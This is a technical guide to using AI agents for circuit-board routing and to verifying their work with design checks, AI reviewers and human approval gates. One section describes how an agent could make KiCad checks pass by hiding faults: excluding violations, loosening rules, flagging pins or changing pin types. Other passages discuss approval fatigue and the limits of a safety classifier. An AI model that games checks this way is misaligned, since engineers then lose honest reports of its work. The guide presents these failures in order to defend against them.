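In the two rows for Claude Haiku 5.5, the same model finished 34.3% of the small boards in one arrangement and 92.9% in the other. A weak result may therefore come from how a team has connected its agent to the router, and changing that connection can help more than buying a stronger model. The model also matters, since the drawing program finished none of the medium boards without a language model but all ten when Claude Opus 5.5 revised its plans.

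The scores for medium and large boards are less certain than they look. By the method used earlier for trials on past boards, the true success rate could be as low as 69% even with ten successes out of ten. The medium score also includes repeat attempts at boards for which the model had failed to give a usable response. On large boards, the difference between 40% and 30% is one board. In Song and colleagues' tests, Freerouting ran with mostly default settings and a limit of ten routing passes, so an engineer who adjusted it for each board might get better results.

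The tests also cover only part of the work. A human designer had already placed the components and proved that each board could be routed. An agent that places the components itself cannot be sure that its layout can be routed. All the medium and large test boards have two layers. Neither GPT-6 Astra nor Claude Fable 5.2 has a published score on these boards.

A board with no rule violations in this test may still break a factory's rules. Many of the designs came from old versions of KiCad, and Song and colleagues relaxed some rules so that the originals would pass in KiCad 9. For example, they turned off the checks for drill sizes and overlapping component outlines, and lowered the minimum distance from copper to the board's edge. They state that nobody should use the benchmark to approve a board for fabrication.

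### Why 94.9% of the connections is not enough

On the large boards, PCBRouteAgent with Claude Opus 5.5 made an average of 94.9% of the required connections. (By coincidence, it also routed 94.9% of the small boards cleanly.) It completed only four of the ten large boards, so the other six averaged about 91.5%.

The ten boards needed 1,178 connections, or about 118 each. If every connection had the same independent chance p of succeeding, a board with 118 of them would be complete with a probability of p¹¹⁸:

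0.949¹¹⁸ ≈ 0.002, or one board in 500

For half the boards to be complete, p would have to be about 99.4%. PCBRouteAgent completed far more than one board in 500 because its failures were concentrated on certain boards, but the calculation shows that even a small shortfall in p can leave most boards incomplete.

The original human layouts show the weakness of the average even more clearly. They averaged 93.8% for connections, slightly less than the agent, because one of the ten scored only about 38% in this evaluation. The other nine were clean boards that somebody could order, while the agent produced only four.

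Vendors sometimes advertise the share of boards that were nearly completed, which is more flattering than the share that were fully completed. Cohen (2026), in *KiCad Autorouter Alternative*, promotes the DeepPCB routing service by reporting that 95.6% of 27,721 boards reached at least 95% completion. A board with 118 connections would meet that threshold with five of them missing. A buyer should ask how many boards reached 100% without a rule violation.

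The remaining connections are also the hardest, because earlier traces have taken the space. On one large board, PCBRouteAgent made 70 of 83 connections. The 13 it missed included the clock and data lines between a controller and a sensor. The agent had drawn the sensor's power trace first and left no room beside the crowded controller pads. On a later attempt, it got the two lines away from the controller by changing layers, but the power trace blocked them at the sensor. Its repair routine then deleted the unfinished lines and kept the trace that blocked them. The human designer had made every connection by using other paths and layers.

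The same thing could easily happen on the thermometer board, which also has a sensor with two data lines. An engineer may have to remove much of such a layout before the last two lines fit, so a board with 95% of its connections routed can be much less than 95% finished.

Picking the best of several attempts can also inflate a score. For PCBWorld's main results, Song and colleagues keep the highest-scoring of five attempts per board. GPT-5.4 gets 65% on small boards this way, against 42% for a single attempt. If the attempts were independent, five would produce at least one clean board 1 − 0.58⁵ = 93% of the time. The real gain is smaller because the model fails on some boards every time.

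Taking the best of several attempts can also change how methods compare, so it is better to compare their single-attempt scores. With the best of five attempts, the trained policy in the table rises from 81% to 94% on small boards, almost level with PCBRouteAgent's single-attempt score, and Freerouting rises from 64% to 78% on medium boards.

A team can still benefit from repeated attempts, because five runs of Freerouting on a medium board take about a minute and KiCad's design rule check can identify a clean board automatically. But the check detects only faults that it has a rule for, so it cannot identify which of five clean boards has the best return path.

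### Faults on fully connected boards

One of PCBRouteAgent's clean boards has a USB connection whose two data traces, D+ and D−, form a matched pair. Both traces measure 30.25 mm in the original layout. The agent made all 55 connections on the board but drew the two traces separately, at 34.03 and 36.49 mm. Its input included a width and a clearance for each net but did not mark these two as a pair.

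This link may work anyway. Signals travel about 150 mm per nanosecond on an ordinary board, so the extra 2.46 mm delays one signal by roughly 16 picoseconds. The link is full-speed USB, in which each bit lasts 83 nanoseconds. At 10 gigabits per second a bit lasts 100 picoseconds, and the same delay would be a serious fault. The gap between the traces also makes the link more sensitive to interference. KiCad's result was the same as for a perfect pair, so somebody has to measure the link to find out whether it works.

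The consequences are worse at high voltage. In *Power Circuit AI* (2026), Hetrich, Sahu and colleagues had a group of agents design a drive for a 1.5-kilowatt, 400-volt motor. The study comes from a research centre of ABB, which makes such drives. It does not name the language model the agents used. One agent turned the request into a specification, others chose parts and wrote the circuit as code, and a layout agent placed the components and started an autorouter. The system sent every rule violation back to the agents until none remained.

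The finished board passed the design rule check with every connection in place. Experts who reviewed it found several serious faults:

- **Spacing.** The layout did not keep to the required creepage and clearance distances, although the board's internal supply is about 540 to 565 volts. A clean check suggests that nobody had entered these distances as rules.
- **Heat.** The power transistors stood in a dense cluster, with no room for a heatsink or for air to flow. The layout agent had respected the outline of each part, but not the space its cooling needs.
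- **Current.** Power and control traces had the same width. The specification calls for a peak current of at least 4 amps. A formula from the IPC-2221 design standard gives a trace about 2 mm wide for a steady 4 amps, if the copper is on an outer layer, 35 micrometres thick, and may warm by 10 °C. A control signal needs perhaps a tenth of that width.
- **Loop size.** The large capacitors were far from some of the transistors they supply, so the current had to flow around a large loop.

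The last fault matters because a loop has inductance, which resists changes in current. When a transistor switches off, the voltage across it briefly rises above the supply:

V(peak) = V(supply) + L × (change in current ÷ time)

Assuming an inductance of 200 nanohenries, a current that falls by 5 amps in 25 nanoseconds raises the voltage by 40 volts. A longer loop or faster switching increases this rise, and a large enough rise destroys the transistor. The review also found that the schematic lacked the diodes that belong across the transistors, which no router could have fixed.

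Hetrich and colleagues conclude that an agent with an autorouter solves the problem of connecting everything, and they plan to add physical effects such as loop size to the feedback the layout agent receives. One board is enough to show that such faults can all be present together despite a perfect score for connections, but not how often they occur.

### A routing procedure

The evidence favours having a person route the few nets with special electrical requirements and a program route the many ordinary ones. Altium's *Automated PCB Routing With the Situs Topological Autorouter* describes a similar use of its autorouter, which can route selected nets or net classes and requires planning beforehand. The work on the thermometer board could go as follows.

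**1. Write the constraints as rules.** This comes before any copper, so that KiCad can apply the rules to hand-drawn traces too. An engineer goes through the table of requirements above and writes down each one that applies. Assuming that the board also sends its readings over USB, two of its rules could be:

```text
(version 1)

(rule "5-volt supply"
  (condition "A.NetName == '+5V'")
  (constraint track_width (min 0.4mm)))

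(rule "USB data pair"
  (condition "A.inDiffPair('/USB_D')")
  (constraint diff_pair_gap (min 0.15mm) (max 0.25mm))
  (constraint diff_pair_uncoupled (max 5mm))
  (constraint skew (max 1mm)))
```

The second rule would have reported the USB traces that PCBRouteAgent drew. The right values for these rules depend on the board's thickness and the manufacturer's process, so the engineer has to calculate them for each project. One rule area keeps ground copper away from the sensor, and another keeps traces off the back layer beneath the USB pair. To test a rule, the engineer can break it on purpose in a scratch copy of the design and confirm that the check reports the violation.

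**2. Route the critical nets.** These are the USB pair, the short connections between the regulator and its capacitors, and the sensor's two data lines. The data lines are slow and electrically undemanding, but they belong in this step because they end at crowded pads, and PCBRouteAgent failed when it left such lines until last. An engineer can draw these nets in perhaps half an hour. An agent can also propose them, as long as the engineer inspects each one before the next step.

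**3. Locking the traces and committing.** Locking marks the traces for KiCad to protect from later changes, and the commit saves a version to compare with the finished layout in step 5.

**4. Delegating the rest.** Freerouting is a good first choice for a board of this size because it is easy to run several times. Some of KiCad's custom rules may be lost in the export to a DSN file, so the engineer should open that file once and check that it contains the intended widths and clearances. If no attempt produces a clean board, a planning agent can take over the connections that failed. PCBRouteAgent's code is public, and a team can also copy its method by having its own agent choose corridors and via positions while KiCad draws the traces.

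The agent needs a limit on its routing attempts. If the same connection has failed four times, placement is often the cause, and rotating the microcontroller by 90 degrees may help more than another hour of routing. Placement changes go back to the engineer because they can affect the traces from step 2.

Some routers can change the circuit as well as the copper layout. KiCadRoutingTools can swap equivalent pins to avoid crossings and then update the schematic to match (haas, 2026, *KiCad automated routing tools*). The schematic update is off by default. A team that turns it on has to do the netlist comparison after every routing run, because a pin swap may also require a firmware change.

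**5. Refill the ground copper and inspect.** Copper fill has caused trouble with Freerouting. In GitHub's *Support copper pours/planes*, a user describes a ground plane that was no longer connected to itself, and another GitHub user often found isolated islands of copper after refilling. These reports are old, but the test takes seconds. The agent refills every zone, runs the design rule check with the approved rules, and compares the layout with the commit from step 3 to confirm that no locked trace has moved.

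The engineer then checks the places where a clean result is the weakest evidence of good routing. On the thermometer board, these are the ground copper under the USB pair, the narrowest point of the 5-volt supply, and any copper that leads from the regulator towards the sensor. Highlighting one net at a time in KiCad makes a detour or a narrow neck easy to see. The engineer should add a rule for any fault before rerouting, because the next run may otherwise repeat it.

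## Automatic checks before a person looks

A clean report from a design tool shows only that the board meets the rules the tool checked. An electrical rule check compares pins with a table of permitted connections, and a design rule check compares distances with limits. Neither uses the components' datasheets. Dumont, Herbert and colleagues (2026) add in *DRCY* that these checks and circuit simulation find only problems that an engineer anticipated by writing a rule, a limit or a test. Teams therefore need several kinds of check, and it makes sense to run the quick ones first.

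### The checks in KiCad

The electrical rule check (ERC) comes first because it needs only the schematic. Redero, in *A Love Letter to... KiCAD ERC*, describes it as a set of heuristics that involves no simulation. If a schematic passes, every pin is either connected or flagged as deliberately unconnected, and no net joins pins of conflicting types.

Pin types limit which wiring errors KiCad can catch. Each pin in a symbol has a type, such as output, power input or passive, and KiCad reports conflicting combinations, such as two outputs on one net. Redero counted roughly 534,000 pins in the KiCad 8 standard library and found that more than half are bidirectional and only 2% are outputs. Bidirectional pins may connect to almost anything, so most swapped signals cause no conflict. Redero once had boards made with the transmit and receive lines of a serial link swapped, and nobody could load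 firmware onto them. Since version 9, an engineer can give a microcontroller's transmit function the output type, and KiCad then reports an error if it is connected to another output.

Redero made two other mistakes that better use of the check could have caught. The first was spelling a supply net both `VDD_3V3` and `VDD-3V3`, which left a processor without power. KiCad's test for similar names catches only differences in capitalization, but other tests can report the stray label or the power pin with no source. The second was a footprint that did not fit its chip. KiCad can compare a footprint's name with a pattern stored in the symbol, but this test is off by default, so a team should turn it on.

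The next check is schematic-to-layout agreement, which KiCad calls parity. It confirms that the layout contains the components and connections in the schematic, so it catches an agent that corrects the schematic without updating the board. It misses mistakes that appear in both. The check is optional, and a command-line run includes it only on request. By default, KiCad treats a pad on the wrong net as a warning, which a team should raise to an error.

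The design rule check (DRC) then checks the copper layout. KiCad's *Inspecting a board* warns that the results may be wrong if the copper zones haven't been refilled, so the check should refill them first. A pass shows that the layout meets the limits set in the project, so those limits have to match the chosen manufacturer's.

### Checking the parts against their datasheets

Parts-list validation begins with simple checks, such as whether each part number exists and whether its package matches the footprint. Comparing each part's ratings with the circuit around it is more valuable. Siemens' *HyperLynx Schematic Analysis* describes a commercial program that looks up every part number in a library built from datasheets. The program reports incorrect symbols, missing pull-up resistors and capacitors used too close to their voltage limit.

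A language model can also extract ratings from datasheets, but the method matters enormously. Qiao and Dick (2026), in *LLM-Driven, Datasheet-Aware Automated Hardware Compatibility Verification...*, compared three methods on seven designs with 34 datasheets:

| Method | Constraints evaluated correctly |
|---|---|
| Upload the datasheets and ask whether the parts are compatible | 14.9% |
| Add written criteria that list the properties to find and the rules to apply | 62.7% |
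| Use DEVICES, a program that divides the work into small steps | 97.5% |

In DEVICES, the model first turns a description of the connections into a graph of power, data and environmental links. For each link, DEVICES retrieves only the properties that the criteria require. The model then writes a short Python script to compare the numbers instead of doing the arithmetic itself. In one example, five complete datasheets came to about 223,000 tokens, while DEVICES needed about 18,000 to write its scripts. When given complete datasheets, the model sometimes combined figures that do not belong together, such as the current limit of one kind of pin and the voltage limits of another.

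Qiao and Dick counted an evaluation as wrong if it reached the right conclusion from the wrong figure, so these percentages are not fault-detection rates. The simplest method may have found more incompatibilities than 14.9% suggests. Even at 97.5%, if a board has 40 constraints and the errors are independent, the program evaluates all of them correctly only 36% of the time (0.975⁴⁰).

DEVICES runs before anyone draws a schematic, when an unsuitable sensor is still easy to replace. A team should repeat the comparison on the final parts list, because an agent may substitute a part later. The program does not yet support switching regulators, whose datasheets often give efficiency only as a graph.

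A program can check a schematic pin by pin. In *PCBSchemaGen* (Zou, Han and colleagues, 2026), a language model assigns each pin in a datasheet one of 32 roles and fills in rule templates. An ordinary program then tests the schematic against the rules and identifies the pin at fault, which gives an agent a specific fault to repair. The test is repeatable, but if the language model misread the pin table, the program will apply the wrong rule each time it runs.

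In a poster on this verifier, Zou and colleagues report that an engineer with over ten years' experience judged more than 500 samples without seeing the program's results. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.913. If the engineer and the program each passed half the samples, chance would give 50% agreement, and this kappa would mean they agreed on about 96%. The poster does not separate the disagreements into missed faults and false alarms.

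### Simulation and manufacturability

Circuit simulation solves the circuit's equations using a model of each component. On the thermometer board, it could show whether the 3.3-volt supply stays steady when the microcontroller suddenly draws more current. But Zou and colleagues point out that simulation presupposes a correct netlist, so it cannot confirm the choice of chip or the real order of its pins. Engineers also have to find or build the models and choose the inputs. A pass covers only the conditions simulated, and the simulation-based score in *EDA Bench* leaves out heat and radio interference.

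Manufacturability analysis looks for features that a factory would struggle to produce or assemble. Examples are slivers of solder mask thin enough to peel off, parts too close together for the placement machine, and small resistors with much more copper at one end, which can stand upright during soldering. The analysis should use the exported Gerber and drill files, because the export can omit a layer even if the design passed DRC. A board that passes can probably be built, but its circuit may still not work. A later section covers the manufacturer's own checks.

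### Five faults on the thermometer board

Suppose a team makes five copies of the thermometer board and puts one fault in each. The table shows which checks should find each fault, based on what each check compares. "AI review" means a second model that reads the schematic, the parts list and the datasheets, but not the layout.

| Fault | ERC | Parity | DRC | Parts list | Simulation | Manufacturability | AI review |
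|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No 5.1-kilohm resistors on the USB-C configuration pins | If the pins have no flag | No | No | With a USB-C rule | With a model of the charger | No | Probably |
| Regulator footprint with its pins in the wrong order | No | No | No | With an approved footprint for each part | No | No | No |
| Sensor rated for less than 3.3 volts | No | No | No | Yes | Only if its model includes the limit | No | Probably |
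| Copper too close together | No | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Regulator that gives off 0.68 watts in a tiny package | No | No | No | With a heat rule | With a thermal model | No | If asked to calculate it |

Three of the five faults pass both ERC and DRC. The missing resistors also pass if the agent has marked the two configuration pins, CC1 and CC2, as deliberately unconnected.

The footprint fault is the hardest to find. Suppose the regulator's pins run ground, output, input, but the footprint's pads are numbered from the other end. The schematic is correct and every pad number matches it, so ERC and parity pass. The leads fit the pads, so the manufacturability analysis passes too. At the first power-up, 5 volts reaches the ground pin and probably destroys the regulator. A reviewer who sees only the schematic cannot find this fault. The best automatic defence is a library in which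 an engineer has compared each part number's footprint with the manufacturer's drawing, plus a script that rejects any other combination of part number and footprint.

The sensor fault is much easier to detect. If the sensor tolerates at most 2 volts, a program only has to compare that limit with the net's 3.3 volts. KiCad's ERC does not make this comparison. It finds a power input connected to a power source and reports no problem.

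The last fault needs a short calculation. At 400 milliamps, the regulator turns (5 − 3.3) × 0.4 = 0.68 watts into heat. Its datasheet gives a thermal resistance, the number of degrees by which the chip warms for each watt. Typical values are around 60 °C per watt for the SOT-223 package, which has a large metal tab, and around 200 °C per watt for the much smaller SOT-23-5:

SOT-223: 0.68 × 60 ≈ 41 °C above the surrounding air

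SOT-23-5: 0.68 × 200 = 136 °C above the surrounding air

In a plastic case at 40 °C, the first chip reaches about 81 °C and the second would reach 176 °C. Many regulators have a limit of 125 °C, so the second would shut down or fail. The same formula gives a rule that a script can apply to any candidate:

Highest acceptable thermal resistance = (125 − 40) ÷ 0.68 = 125 °C per watt

The margin should be generous because datasheet values come from a standard test board, which may have more copper than a small thermometer's board. The rule protects only the regulator, so keeping the regulator's heat away from the sensor requires a separate placement rule.

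### How an agent can silence a check

An agent told to reach zero errors can either repair the faults or hide them, and the error count will be the same. Every method of hiding a fault also has a legitimate use. For example, a label that touches the board's edge may not matter if nobody intends to print the label. Commercial tools also let users hide faults. Altium's *Validating Your Design Project* describes a "No ERC" marker that suppresses violations at one point in a circuit.

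In KiCad, an agent has at least six ways to remove an error without correcting the design:

| Change | Where KiCad stores it | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Flag a pin as deliberately unconnected | Schematic | A list of all flagged pins |
| Change a pin's type to "free", which never causes a warning | Symbol | A comparison with the approved library |
| Add a power flag to a net that has no supply | Schematic | A list of all power flags |
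| Exclude a single violation | Project settings | A list of exclusions, with reasons |
| Ignore a whole type of violation | Project settings | A comparison with the approved settings |
| Loosen a limit | Project settings or custom rules | A comparison with the approved rules |

KiCad saves exclusions and ignored tests from one run to the next, so an exclusion that made sense in March may still hide a violation in December. According to its changelog, KiBot now displays its "big OK mark" even when every violation is excluded, so a team that looks only for this mark cannot distinguish a board with no violations from one with thirty excluded violations.

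When somebody excludes a violation in the DRC window, KiCad's command-line report marks it as excluded and includes any comment. A bug report on KiCad's tracker shows that in versions 9.0.7 and 10.0.1, the command-line report lists the violation as an ordinary error if the exclusion is written as a custom rule. This keeps the fault visible, but an agent might respond by loosening the limit until the error disappears.

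It is better to instruct the agent to correct every violation it can and report the rest with an explanation. This makes the agent less likely to manipulate the check, but the team still needs a check that the agent cannot influence.

### Repeating the checks on a clean machine

The agent can run any check in its own copy as often as it likes, but only for its own use. The results that count come from a separate computer or a fresh container that the agent cannot access. The benchmark in *Is Agentic AI Ready for Real-World Hardware Engineering?* (2026), which tests agents on chip-design code, similarly keeps its checker and run scripts outside the folder that agents can edit.

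The clean machine fetches the agent's commit and restores the approved project settings and custom rules, so any violation that the agent hid by changing those files reappears. It then runs both checks, using options from Keeth's manual:

```bash
kicad-cli sch erc --severity-all --exit-code-violations \
  --format json --output erc.json thermometer.kicad_sch

kicad-cli pcb drc --schematic-parity --refill-zones \
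  --severity-all --exit-code-violations \
  --format json --output drc.json thermometer.kicad_pcb
```

The option `--severity-all` includes warnings and excluded violations in the report, and `--exit-code-violations` lets a script stop the release if the report lists any. The script can compare the report with a list of exclusions an engineer has approved and stop only for entries that are not on it.

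Restoring the rule files does not remove flags from the schematic, because they are part of the drawing. A short script therefore has to extract them and compare them with the last approved version:

```text
Pins flagged as deliberately unconnected
  Approved earlier:  J1.A8 (SBU1), J1.B8 (SBU2), U1.14, U1.15
  New:               J1.A5 (CC1),  J1.B5 (CC2)
```

An engineer who knows USB-C would notice the second line immediately, but in a full schematic the same two flags are small crosses among dozens of others. The list should also cover power flags, changed pin types and every remaining exclusion. The agent may suggest a reason for each entry, but an engineer has to accept it.

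The approved settings will sometimes be out of date. For example, if the agent has legitimately added a net class for the USB data pair, restoring the approved file removes it. The engineer should review the new class and add it to the approved file before the final run.

### How well AI reviewers find faults

AI reviewers can do some of the checks that fixed rules can't and that would otherwise need human judgement. Dumont and colleagues describe one such system, DRCY, a product of their employer, AllSpice. It divides a schematic into groups, such as a regulator and its capacitors, and finds a datasheet for each part. One agent scores the information extracted from each datasheet and can request a different source. Several copies of a review agent then examine each group separately, pin by pin. Another agent combines their findings, giving more weight to those that several copies reported.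 Reviewing a ten-page schematic with 50 to 100 different components takes less than 20 minutes.

To judge such a tool, a buyer needs its detection rate (the share of real faults it finds) and its false-alarm rate. Dumont and colleagues publish neither. The closest evidence is AllSpice's *How hardware engineering teams evaluate DRCY* (2026), the company's own account of a two-week trial at an American defence electronics manufacturer. DRCY flagged 26 issues, including four genuine faults that had already passed human review. It also found all the faults engineers had planted.

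Finding four faults that trained reviewers had missed is a useful result. But AllSpice does not state how many faults the engineers planted, so the claim that DRCY found "all" of them is hard to assess. The method used earlier for trials on past boards gives a lower bound on the true detection rate of 29% if it found three out of three, and 88% if it found 30 out of 30. One engineer in the account makes a weaker claim, recalling that DRCY caught "a lot of the intentional issues" in a first schematic.

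The false-alarm rate is also unclear because the account does not state how many of the other 22 issues were planted, genuine or wrong. It describes two causes of error. DRCY sometimes used the datasheet for a different version of a part, and it reported parts that the designers had intentionally left off some versions of a board. AllSpice's *Using AI in schematic design reviews* acknowledges that false positives remain and that the tool does not perform a full layout analysis.

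Even a small error rate can fill a report with false alarms. Suppose a schematic has 200 pins and one real fault. A reviewer that finds 80% of faults and wrongly flags 2% of sound pins will produce, on average, about four false alarms and 0.8 real findings, so only about one finding in six is real. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much a respin of the board costs. If an engineer takes 15 minutes to dismiss a false alarm, at $100 an hour, each one costs $25. Qiao and Dick cite an industry average of $44,000 per respin, which equals the cost of 1,760 false alarms, while a $200 respin of a hobby board equals the cost of eight.

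A team can measure both rates on its own designs by planting one fault in each of 20 copies of past schematics, mixing in unchanged originals, and counting the planted faults found and the false findings per original. The faults should include those that caused real respins. Each finding should identify the pin, the net and the datasheet page so an engineer can check it quickly. Electronic Design's *Can AI Really Review a Schematic?* (2026), contributed by the company E-Sharp, likewise argues that every conclusion must be traceable to the schematic and the parts list.

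The reviewer should receive the netlist as text instead of a picture of the schematic. *MultModLM* (2026), a benchmark in which models draw schematics of chip logic, found that AI judges did not interpret the drawings reliably and did not reliably catch subtle functional errors in drawings that looked plausible. Chip logic differs from a circuit board, but KiCad can export the exact connections, so there is no reason to add this source of error.

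### How independent a second model is

A second reviewer is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first. If two reviewers each miss 20% of faults independently, both miss only 4%. Now suppose that 10% of faults are invisible to both, perhaps because the datasheet is ambiguous or both models learned the same wrong rule. Each reviewer still misses 20% overall, so it misses one-ninth of the remaining faults:

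Missed by both = 0.10 + 0.90 × (1/9)² ≈ 11%

Adding a hundred reviewers with the same blind spot would not reduce this below 10%. DRCY's repeated runs have the same limitation. They can remove random errors, but if the model misinterprets a component, every run may give the same wrong answer.

The same problem affects an agent that reviews its own design. Language models used as judges tend to favour their own output, so a model may rate a board it designed too highly. Using a model from another company for the review is a simple precaution, but it does not guarantee independence, since models from different companies are trained on much of the same public material.

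Adding a reviewer could make the designing agent less careful if its instructions suggest that another agent will catch its mistakes. The reviewer alone should therefore be responsible for a written checklist, and the designing agent should still have to pass every check before handing over its work.

The two agents should not discuss the board during the review. The reviewer starts in a new session with read-only access to the requirements, netlist, parts list and approved datasheets. It should not see the designer's decision log at first, because a confident explanation for a missing resistor could persuade it that the resistor is unnecessary. Withholding the log will cause some false alarms about intentional choices, so the reviewer can read the log in a second pass, after the harness has saved the original findings. It can then comment on the findings, but neither agent can delete them.

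## Human review and approval

A board can pass every automatic check and still be wrong for its purpose, so a person has to decide whether the work may continue. The protection this gives depends on how often the agent stops for approval and what the person sees each time.

### Four gates instead of hundreds of prompts

A team can have a person approve every tool call, or it can let the agent work freely in its own copy of the design and stop only at a few review gates until a named person approves the work.

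Most tool calls are too small to judge individually. A reviewer can't tell from the request whether a capacitor should move by 2 mm, because that depends on where the other parts end up. If the agent needs 300 calls for the thermometer board and each approval takes 30 seconds, the reviewer spends two and a half hours approving calls and never looks at the whole board. Four half-hour reviews would take two hours, and each would cover a complete piece of work.

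The gates belong where the next stage builds on the last one and makes its mistakes more expensive to correct:

| Gate | What the engineer approves | Example of a fault to catch here |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | The written specification, before the agent chooses parts | Nobody mentioned the closed plastic case |
| Schematic | The circuit and the parts list, before layout | A 51-kilohm resistor on a USB-C pin |
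| Layout | Placement and copper, before export | The sensor sits beside the regulator |
| Release | The exact files for the manufacturer | The package contains last week's drill file |

A person approves the manufacturing order separately. On a dense board, layout approval works better in two steps, with placement approved before routing, because moving a component after routing means redrawing its traces.

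Layout can also need the most human work. Quilter's *Cleaning Up* (2025) reports that engineers spent 26.5 of the 38.5 design hours on its AI-routed computer board cleaning up the layout. They spent most of that time enlarging areas of power copper and adjusting trace lengths, partly because the router had ignored the delay that vias add.

Each approval should apply to one Git commit, because otherwise the agent could get approval for one circuit and release another. If the agent later swaps two microcontroller pins to make routing easier, the schematic approval lapses and the engineer reviews the new netlist comparison.

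If the team is large enough, the reviewer should be someone who did not direct the agent. Applied EE's *Early Design Reviews* explains that designers stop noticing some errors in their own schematics because the brain fills in what it expects to see. An engineer who has spent the afternoon correcting an agent's work may miss errors in it for the same reason. Someone who works alone can at least wait until the next day before reviewing the design.

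A few approvals during the work are still worthwhile. Rule changes and outside files come up rarely, and a bad one can weaken every later check. Approval prompts for deletions are the first to drop if they become frequent, because deletions are easy to spot and reverse.

### How approval becomes a habit

The best figures on approval fatigue come from Claude Code, which used to ask users by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so a high acceptance rate does not prove carelessness. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, which suggests they think harder about a whole plan than about a single command.

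Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects. An engineer may check a board more carefully when the company will pay for it. Testers who click through quickly may also be the ones who reach 50 prompts, which could explain part of the decline during a session. Anthropic used these results to justify making its own automatic approval the default. Even so, a team would need strong evidence of its own before relying on a person who answers hundreds of prompts.

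The automatic approval, called auto mode, uses a classifier, a model that decides whether each action is safe. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. A team can use such a classifier for routine calls, but it is meant to catch actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the working environment, so it would probably not block a change from 5.1 to 51 kilohms. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised, and Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review with auto mode where the stakes are high.

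### How often people miss faults

Reviewers also make mistakes when they have only a few things to approve. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output despite evidence against it.

There are few measurements of the share of faults that engineers find when they review schematics. AllSpice mentions 12 engineers per review cycle in its account of the DRCY trial, but does not report how many of the planted faults they would have found. The closest figures come from comparable inspections.

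In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students searched 320 pictures of circuit boards for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults. Some worked alone, and the others checked boards that a robot had apparently already inspected. The robot marked every defect in the first three-quarters of the pictures, then missed five. People working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects, while people checking after the robot found 3.3. Both groups looked at almost the entire surface of the boards, so the second group probably looked with less attention. An engineer can likewise scroll through every sheet of an agent's schematic without checking it carefully.

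In *Detecting mistakes in engineering models*, Savoie and Frey (2012) had 54 engineers use a model to improve a design, without telling them that it contained a planted mistake. When questioned afterwards, 14 of the 27 who changed one factor at a time identified the mistake, compared with one of the 27 who changed several factors together. Savoie and Frey attribute the difference to engineers being able to predict the effect of a single change and notice when the result is surprising. This is another reason to have one commit per design decision. A reviewer knows what else should have changed when a commit only moves the sensor, but this is much harder to work out when the commit also replaces the regulator.

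Experts can miss errors in AI output. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors, including 55% of the largest and 29% of the smallest, and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They also often recognised a problem without changing their own rating, so a review gate needs a rule that reviewers who doubt a result must either correct it or explain in writing why they didn't.

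Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a medical review, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

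In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), by contrast, people at the United States Military Academy and members of the general public both rejected correct AI advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that automation bias was weak or absent in most studies where experts did tasks from their own work. Many of the studies that found strong bias used paid online workers with no stake in the answer. An engineer reviewing a familiar kind of board may therefore do much better than Anthropic's testers, but a team can't know how much better without measuring it.

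Better agents make faults harder for reviewers to catch, because people tend to miss things they rarely find. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) describes how airports address this by inserting pictures of fake weapons into baggage scans. A team could plant a fault in a copy of every fifth design and reveal it straight after the review. The harness must block the release of that copy, whatever the reviewer decides. If reviewers find 14 of 20 planted faults, the 95% confidence interval for their true detection rate is 46% to 88%. This estimate is rough, but it is based on the team's own reviewers and boards.

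### Whether reviewers can keep up

Agents can produce designs faster than engineers can review them, and software companies have already had this problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a company that set out to double their output with AI. Output per developer roughly doubled within ten months. Total proposed code changes rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

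The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. AI reviewers covered much of the gap. Yet the share of changes that developers later reverted did not rise, and He and colleagues found no burst of bug fixes after AI-written changes.

Much of the earlier review may have been unnecessary, but reverts are a crude measure of quality. He and colleagues point out that reverts do not capture defects, incidents or hard-to-maintain code, and that their share can look smaller because the total has grown. The evidence rules out a sudden drop in quality, but not a gradual one.

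Even the favourable interpretation may not apply to circuit boards. Correcting a manufactured board takes a respin, and its faults usually take longer to discover than faults in software. The company in the study also handled thousands of changes a month, enough to notice a small increase in reverts. If a team orders 20 boards a year and its faulty designs rise from one to two, the rate has doubled, but the team could easily blame bad luck.

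The reviewers' behaviour is more likely to carry over. The typical reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, but approved roughly twice as many changes without comment. A hardware team should therefore decide how many reviews each engineer can do properly and let finished designs wait. If a schematic review takes two hours and an engineer has six hours a week for reviews, that engineer can review three schematics a week, however many the agents produce.

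### What the reviewer receives

Reviewers need evidence they can check quickly. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another medical review, people defer to AI more when its output is hard to verify, and explanations do not reliably prevent this. So the datasheet page with a regulator's limits is more useful than the agent's fluent account of why it chose that part. The harness should build as much of the packet as it can from stored files and reports, and mark the parts that the agent wrote.

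| In the packet | Requirements gate | Schematic gate | Layout gate | Release gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of changes | New and altered requirements | Parts and nets added, removed or changed | Parts moved, nets rerouted | Anything changed since the layout approval |
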